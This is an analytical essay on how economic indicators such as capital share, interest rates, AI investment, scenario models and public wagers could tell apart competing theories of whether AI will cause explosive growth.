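| What to watch | What acceleration predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifts slowed consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
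| Capital share | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods relative to wages | Fall faster and faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell 0.2% a year after 2000 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
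| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

For the two positive tests, he also estimated how long each trend would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when the capital share passes 80 percent. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the American capital share would reach 80 percent around 2100. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach a singularity.

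Nordhaus gives the 2100 date a margin of 20 years either way, which looks much too narrow. At the trend he reports since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, capital's share of income would not reach 80 percent until after 2200. His measure of capital income also includes depreciation, housing and some of the earnings of the self-employed, so part of the rise may be unrelated to machines.

More basically, the extrapolation assumes that the trend will not break, but in models of accelerating growth it breaks when machines learn to do work that only people could do before. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* makes the related objection that the tests apply an opinionated model to a small amount of short-term data. Although the tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way in 2015, they are weak evidence about what would happen after AI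 improved.

### What the 2021 version changed

The published article, Nordhaus (2021), has six tests. Its changes largely follow a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017), which dropped the tests of capital prices and wages. The draft also took consumer spending off the main list, because spending ever more on computing cannot cause a singularity by itself. It could raise growth only as far as the growth rate of computing.

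Nordhaus replaced them with the elasticity of substitution itself. He estimates it at 1.08 for 1948 to 2014 if technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. The first value implies eventual acceleration and the second implies stagnation. He concludes that the data provide little evidence, if any, about this crucial parameter.

The other new test is for productivity growth that statisticians have missed. If they greatly underestimate how much better computers get each year, an airline that uses those computers would seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and its measured productivity growth would speed up. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries outside information technology and found no general acceleration.

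That leaves improvements that consumers enjoy directly, such as better phones. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians missed 10 percentage points of annual productivity growth in these products, which Nordhaus considers an upper bound, they would understate national growth by 0.25 points a year. Both drafts give the figure as 0.025, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Even an understatement of 0.25 points would be too small to hide a singularity, but it is a quarter of the 1 percent productivity growth he reports for the years since 2000.

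### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this approach into a monthly scoreboard, the Transformation Tracker. The lab's researchers keep Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. They drop the elasticity because they cannot get consistent, up-to-date estimates of it, and they drop the test of missed productivity growth because nobody publishes a regular series. They also drop the capital-output ratio because it could move in either direction. They add indicators such as interest rates, energy use and how much labour remains in supply chains.

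On 1 July 2026, the twelve indicators had these grades:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
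| Contradictory | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. When it launched the scoreboard in June, under the name Takeoff Tracker, it graded real interest rates as neutral. That was the only grade that changed between the two readings.

The researchers grade each indicator in four steps:

1. They fit a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far and for how long it tends to stray from the trend.
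2. They simulate many alternative histories with the same behaviour and refit the trend to each, to allow for error in the original fit.
3. They simulate what would have happened after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the indicator had only fluctuated around its 2010 level.
4. They compare the actual average over the past year with these simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one from the 80th to the 95th is mild. Anything at or below the 20th is contradictory.

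### How much of the score is chance

Even if nothing had changed, an average of 0.6 of the twelve indicators (5 percent) would fall in the strong category and 1.8 (15 percent) in the mild one. The actual counts are two and four. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach at least the mild category by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

But the twelve indicators are not independent. Output growth and labour productivity growth usually rise and fall together, and three of the indicators measure overlapping kinds of information capital. If the twelve contained only as much information as six independent ones, the equivalent result would be at least three out of six, which would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time.

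The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose an industry's share of assets has risen by 0.4 points every year since 1997 and usually stays within 2 points of its trend. By 2026 it would be 6.4 points above its 2010 level, and the method would grade it as strong evidence even though its growth rate had never changed. Both indicators graded strong fit this description. The lab notes that each "continues its historical upward trend", and both trends began before modern AI. They are also much the same two series that passed Nordhaus's tests in 2015.

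The researchers chose this baseline so that persistent trends would count as evidence. There is a reasonable case for this, since the theory predicts that capital's share will approach 100 percent, and a share that has climbed for decades is closer to 100 percent than one that has not. But a rising capital share is also compatible with slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's data show the same rise, yet their bottleneck model predicts modest growth for decades.

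If the two strong indicators counted as neutral because they had only followed their old trends, four mild results would remain. Even if the indicators were independent, at least four would land above the 80th percentile by chance about a fifth of the time. It would be useful to grade every indicator against both its 2010 level and its extrapolated trend. The first comparison would show whether the economy resembles the one the theory predicts, and the second would show whether anything has changed since AI improved.

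The grades also measure only how unusual a value would be in an unchanged economy. A likelihood ratio would require knowing how likely that value would be if growth were about to explode. Electricity generation has a mild grade because of a slight upturn, which every theory would predict when companies build many data centres.

### Capital's share along the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is the tracker's most original indicator. It measures how much of the price of a product ends up with owners of capital after following the money through every supplier. For any industry,

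network-adjusted share = direct capital share + sum over suppliers of (supplier's share of the price × supplier's network-adjusted share)

For example, take a server that sells for a dollar. Its maker pays 40 cents to a chip company, which in turn pays 12 cents to a silicon supplier:

| Company | Amount it keeps | Paid to owners of capital | Paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | 60 cents | 40 cents | 20 cents |
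| Chip company | 28 cents | 20 cents | 8 cents |
| Silicon supplier | 12 cents | 5 cents | 7 cents |
| Total | 100 cents | 65 cents | 35 cents |

The network-adjusted capital share is 65 percent. If the server maker replaced all its own workers with robots and the price stayed the same, the share would rise to 85 percent. The other 15 cents of each dollar spent on a server would still pay people at the chip and silicon companies. Machines could make more machines without human labour only if the share reached 100 percent.

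This makes the indicator a fairly direct test of the theory that machines will multiply on their own. The July reading suggests that this has not begun, because the share in electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century. A future rise would not necessarily mean new automation, though. If the chip company raised its prices, its extra profit would count as capital income and increase the share.

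### Why the capital-output ratio could go either way

Nordhaus expects capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approaches. The Stanford researchers expect the capital-output ratio to fall eventually, because each unit of capital will produce more. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count capital.

Suppose a company replaces its servers with new ones that cost the same and run twice as fast, and its output rises by 50 percent. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality, so by his measure capital would double and the ratio of capital to output would rise by a third. Measured by cost, capital would not change and the ratio would fall by a third.

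Companies may build data centres years before AI can do enough work to fill them, which would at first raise the capital-output ratio even when capital is measured by cost. A rising ratio could therefore come shortly before explosive growth, or it could mean that companies had built too many data centres. If growth did become explosive, the ratio would later have to fall a long way. In the simple economy where machines do everything, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines that produce their own cost in about nine months, which is a capital-output ratio of about 0.75, far lower than in any rich country today.

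### What interest rates reveal

The tracker includes interest rates partly because they reflect expectations. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that anyone who expects transformative AI should want a higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. People have little reason to save for 2045 if they expect to be much richer by then, or if they fear that AI will kill everyone first, so borrowers must offer them more. A high rate would therefore not show which outcome investors expected.

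In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) goes further and treats a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent as completely inconsistent with human-level AI within 20 years. That claim is too strong, because a one-year rate mainly reflects what people expect over the next year and is weak evidence about 2040.

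Even long-term interest rates respond only modestly to the prospect of explosive growth. Suppose investors see a 50 percent chance that, before 2056, AI will make them so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose half its value, because the payment would matter only if the explosion did not happen. Its annual yield would rise by just 2.3 percentage points.

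The 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent in May 2023, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses 2.7 percent for 2026. If AI were the only cause of the rise, the same calculation would put the chance of an explosion at 28 percent. But there are several other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that real rates in major economies have reached their highest level in more than a decade as both AI companies and governments borrow more. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks that expected productivity gains may also contribute. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Minneapolis Fed, 2026) finds that spending on data centres pushes rates up, but that weaker investment in housing offsets this for now.

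AI news can also lower interest rates. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a day in October when the nominal 10-year Treasury yield fell to 5.10 percent even though inflation was higher than expected.

Economists also disagree about whether faster growth should, in theory, raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that brings new kinds of goods can give people a reason to save. Someone who expected a cure for dementia in 2045 might want more money then. Nordhaus predicts that real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates. That is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital eventually produces more output every year and should therefore earn a higher return.

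### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for the investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. Together, the five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

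They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. The $155 billion they spent then implies a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by x, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to x times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

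620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x] = 2,452

where 2,452 is their total investment from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars. The solution is x = 2.7, so productivity in the AI sector must nearly triple. The answer depends on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If half of it went to things like warehouses, and that half continued unchanged, the same equation gives 4.4.

To project GDP, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI has a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. By 2030, cumulative GDP growth is 5 percentage points higher than otherwise if neither jump happens and 58 points higher if both do. AI's share of the economy is then between 8 and 39 percent. The investment data support the first jump much better than the later ones, because Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent figure to represent maximum uncertainty.

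The GDP figures also assume that bottlenecks, the main objection to rapid growth, don't arise. Wachter and Wachter add AI's output to the rest of the economy's output, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. They acknowledge that AI-related growth could stall if the two are complements, and they treat this as part of the uncertainty about whether further jumps will occur. Someone who expects strong bottlenecks could accept that productivity in the AI sector has nearly tripled and still expect a much smaller gain in GDP.

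Wachter and Wachter infer growth of about 7 percent a year after 2030 from share prices. They think investors in American shares require a real return of about 8 percent. Dividends provide only about 1.06 percent of the share price, so investors must expect dividends to grow by the difference. But companies also return cash by buying back their own shares. If dividends and buybacks together came to 2.5 percent of the share price, for illustration, the implied growth of total payouts would be 5.5 percent.

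In this model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point despite high expected growth, because the future is also much riskier and investors will accept a low return on safe assets. The extra return they demand on shares rises by about 3 percentage points. A small rise in safe rates is therefore weak evidence against rapid growth.

### Beliefs about the theories

Prices and investment reflect which theory people expect to hold, but those people can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies the productivity boom that managers expect, and that this boom may be a bubble. Companies might also overinvest because each hopes to win the whole market, though at most one can. Cautious managers might instead invest too little.

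Whether AI spending looks too high or too low depends on the theory. The $755 billion forecast for 2026 is very hard to justify under Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 percent in a decade. Yet it is only about 3 percent of the $25 trillion that was optimal for 2025 in GATE's default simulation. The managers deciding how much to spend seem to expect something between the two.

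How much investors' bets should change anyone else's mind depends on how well investors can recognise a transformative technology. Suppose that investment booms accompany 80 percent of technologies that turn out to be transformative and 40 percent of those that merely attract a lot of excitement. A boom would be twice as likely if AI were transformative than if it were merely exciting, so seeing one would raise a 10 percent estimate of the probability that AI is transformative to about 18 percent.

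Someone who has already studied how people use AI should update less on investors' optimism. Investors look at the same adoption surveys, test results and revenue figures as economists do. Unless investors also have private information, such as knowledge of unreleased models or signed contracts, treating their optimism as separate confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

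## Why different theories can fit the same early data

Neither market prices nor national statistics have settled which theory is right, and a sceptic could argue that no early data will. The best support for that position comes from Jones and Tonetti, who simulated three futures for the American economy and found that output per person follows almost the same path in all three for 75 years. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income stays near 36 percent.

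### Three futures with the same first 75 years

The model ranks tasks by how productive machines are at them compared with people, and machines take over the highest-ranked tasks first. Jones and Tonetti fitted this ranking to their estimates of automation between 1950 and 2023. Those estimates contain no information about the last few percent of tasks to be automated, so Jones and Tonetti tried three possibilities for those tasks.

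The choice makes almost no difference to the tasks that machines are close to taking over now. By a rough calculation from their formula, reserving the last 3 percent of tasks for people has this effect on the next task in line:

| Share of tasks still left to people | Reduction in machines' relative productivity on the next task |
|---|---|
| 19% (2023) | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 3% | 100% |

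The simulated paths separate at about the time the human share of tasks falls to 5 percent. At the historical pace of automation, the fall from 19 to 5 percent would take nearly 80 years. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, it would take a little over 30 years, and the paths would separate before 2060. Capital's share of income would add little warning, because with 5 percent of tasks left, it would differ by less than 3 percentage points between the future with permanent human tasks and the one where they dwindle away.

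Early data can therefore show how fast automation is proceeding long before they show how far it will go. In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, compared with about 2 percent if automation continues at its historical pace. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti also modeled a one-off 25 percent rise in research productivity, which left output 22 percent above trend after twenty years instead of 4 percent. Either change would be large enough for statisticians to notice.

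Knowing the speed of automation might still not be enough to tell whether growth will explode. If human tasks dwindle but never vanish, growth explodes only if automation is fast enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula puts the threshold at about 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and their estimate of the historical rate, which came from ChatGPT, is 1.7 percent. Nobody can measure automation precisely enough to tell whether the economy is above or below the threshold.

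But all three futures come from the same bottleneck model, so the 75-year figure does not measure how long it would take to distinguish that model from one in which growth explodes in the 2030s.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

A shorter version of the problem appears in the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026. The three scenarios share one model, with σ at 0.5, and differ in what they assume about AI and the job market. These are the main values for the start of 2030:

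| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
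| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest result is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial one matches the forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme one with models of accelerating growth. All three scenarios leave out the feedback from AI research to AI itself, so they are not rival theories. Finding out which one is closest would show how fast AI is spreading and improving, but not whether that feedback exists.

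All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026, and Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They write that the muted labour data so far could mean the economy is on the modest path or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. They conclude that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios today.

Economists who read an early draft disagreed even about the present. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where visitors can run the model with their own assumptions, reports that some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

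### How long growth figures take to decide

GDP growth is a poor way to separate theories that make similar predictions, because it moves around a lot for other reasons. Suppose that these other causes typically push annual growth 1.5 percentage points above or below its average, that the deviations follow a bell curve, and that each year is independent of the last. If growth in one year comes in exactly where the faster theory predicts, then

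likelihood ratio = exp[ gap² / (2 × noise²) ]

where the gap is the difference between the two predictions and the noise is 1.5 points. The average over several years is more precise, and the two predictions are two standard errors apart after (2 × noise / gap)² years.

| Gap in predicted growth | Likelihood ratio from one year | Years to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.02 | 100 |
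| 1 point | 1.25 | 9 |
| 3 points (substantial and modest in 2030) | 7.4 | 1 |
| 13 points (extreme and modest in 2030) | more than a trillion | less than 1 |

With a gap of 0.3 points, a century of data would raise someone's confidence from 50 percent to only 88 percent. A gap of 13 points would be obvious within a year, although the trillion figure is too large to take literally because wars and pandemics cause bigger swings than a bell curve allows.

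Small gaps are even harder to detect in practice, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. Jones and Tonetti's January draft started from a trend of 1.4 percent a year, and their March version started from 2 percent. That 0.6-point revision is twice the 0.3-point gap in the example, and waiting longer would not remove the uncertainty.

### Inputs that separate before output does

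People who think testing is already possible reply that economists should watch the causes of growth instead of growth itself. AI Frontiers argues that government agencies already collect much of the necessary data on wages, patents and adoption, and that the problem is a lack of attention. The basic point is sound, but it is too optimistic about some of the tests. Estimating σ would require tracking spending on a fixed basket of tasks, which no agency does.

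AI's effect shows up late in output because it is roughly the product of AI's reach, its use and the saving per use. While all three are small, their product is tiny. If each doubles, the product rises eightfold. Measuring the three separately could reveal each doubling well before the total effect is large enough to show up in GDP.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and use both follow S-shaped curves. Their equations imply the following shares of all human work done with AI:

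| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

If researchers could estimate this share with a standard error of about 30 percent of its value, the modest and extreme scenarios would be about four standard errors apart by January 2028, and the modest and substantial scenarios would be almost two apart.

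If we ignore unemployment, the same equations imply growth during 2027 of roughly 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.3 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Unemployment would lower the last figure somewhat. So national accounts for 2027 could probably identify the extreme scenario too, but they could not tell the other two apart, whereas usage data might.

The scenarios already differ in some inputs at their start in mid-2026. They assume savings per use equivalent to cost reductions of 26, 30 and 36 percent, and that 50, 75 or 90 percent of AI use replaces a worker outright. Researchers could in principle test these assumptions today, but the automation share they find would depend on which customers they count, because automation is much more common in business use of Claude than in chat. Estimates of the saving vary even more. Anthropic's estimate of the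 gain from Claude conversations is roughly four times the figure that Korinek and colleagues take from trials and leading firms.

Better usage data would help most with the question of speed. They would not reveal σ, which governs the strength of bottlenecks, because AI could do 7.5 percent of all work whether they were severe or mild, and output would be nearly the same in both cases. Telling those theories apart early requires evidence on how spending responds to falling prices.

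AI's share of the economy could overstate or understate its effect. Diane Coyle points out in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent. Both transformed the economy and then became cheap. A small share for AI in 2035 would therefore be consistent with AI having transformed the economy or having changed it very little. The fall in the price of light distinguishes electricity from a minor invention much better than electricity's share of GDP does. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second in the late twentieth.

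### How adjustable lags protect a theory

A theory of growth cannot predict what will happen in a particular year without extra assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how soon they can build data centres and how fast wages adjust. When a prediction fails, defenders of the theory can blame one of these assumptions instead.

Assumptions about lags are the easiest to adjust, and a long enough lag could reconcile almost any level of AI capability with almost any growth rate. AI Frontiers excuses the lack of evidence for explosive growth because advocates of that view "are not making a claim about 2026", and notes that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20. Sceptics also rely on lags. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but expect slow growth over the next 10 to 15 years, partly because of delays in adoption. They decline to argue about 2080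 or 2100.

Lags are real, so a theory can include them, but it should state them in advance. Suppose someone expects AI to make growth accelerate after a lag that is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 40 years. If nothing has happened after 15 years, the 5- and 10-year lags are ruled out. Someone who began with even odds between this theory and one that predicts no acceleration should now give this theory a 33 percent chance. A defender who quietly drops the two short lags and stays at 50 percent is ignoring the 15 years of data.

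A flexible theory also gains less support when it succeeds. If growth accelerates in year 5, a theory that predicted that year gains four times as much support as one that gave equal probability to four dates, including year 5.

Wages show how a different assumption can hide an effect. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with different speeds of wage adjustment in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work:

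| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Pay per worker compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap closes each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

An economist who tracked only pay would see a collapse in the first case and a small rise in the last, even though AI's abilities and use were identical. Tracking only unemployment would lead to the opposite mistake. Tracking total pay, which is pay multiplied by the number of jobs, avoids most of the problem because it falls in all three cases, by about 43, 31 and 26 percent in these occupations. If a prediction about total pay failed, it would be much harder to explain the failure by arguing that wages adjust slowly.

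Average pay across the economy is a worse test. In the extreme scenario, it ends 9 percent below its no-AI path if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, but 30 percent above that path if unlimited capital is available at an unchanged return. A forecast of AI's effect on average wages therefore also needs an assumption about how quickly investment will respond.

### A bet on growth above 15 percent

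A bet with a fixed date is one way to stop people adjusting their theories afterwards. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out such a bet, agreed in August. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 on very fast growth, against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll.

The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline prevents a mere recovery from a recession from counting. If output fell by 15 percent and then returned to its old level, it would have grown by almost 18 percent without exceeding its peak. Another clause excludes AI systems from the population, in case official statistics ever include them.

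At these odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. This figure is an imperfect measure of what either side believes, because someone who expected an explosion to make everyone rich might care less about winning money in that world, and because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

The bet would refute different theories depending on the result:

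| Forecast | If growth reaches 15% | If it does not by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's task accounting | Refuted | Survives |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Refuted | Survives |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Refuted, as growth is still below 10% in 2040 | Survives |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Survives | Refuted |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | Survives | Barely affected |

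In the extreme scenario, growth per person would be about 16 percent in the year to January 2030, only just enough for Moll to lose the bet. Moll would win even if other bold forecasts came true. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll would still win with growth of 12 percent, which would be the fastest in the United States since the Second World War and would contradict Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

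A win for Moll would also be fairly weak evidence against accelerating growth in general. Suppose someone thinks a theory of acceleration has a 50 percent chance of being right and, if it is right, a year of 15 percent growth has a 40 percent chance of occurring by 2033. Multiplying these gives the 20 percent chance implied by the odds. If no such year occurs by then, the person's confidence in the theory should fall from 50 to about 38 percent.

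A later deadline would test slower versions of the theory. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, running until January 2043, on whether either world output or world primary energy consumption will exceed 130 percent of its previous peak in any year. The energy condition could detect a rapid build-up of machines even if GDP statistics missed some of their output. However, 30 percent growth for the whole world is much harder to reach than 15 percent for one rich country.

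Bets on several thresholds would be more informative than either wager. Contracts on whether American growth per person will exceed 3, 5, 10 and 15 percent by 2033 would distinguish Acemoglu's view from Moll's, and Moll's from Amodei's. A bet on AI's share of all work in January 2028 could distinguish the Anthropic Institute's scenarios almost six years before Moll's deadline, if both sides agreed beforehand on how to measure that share.
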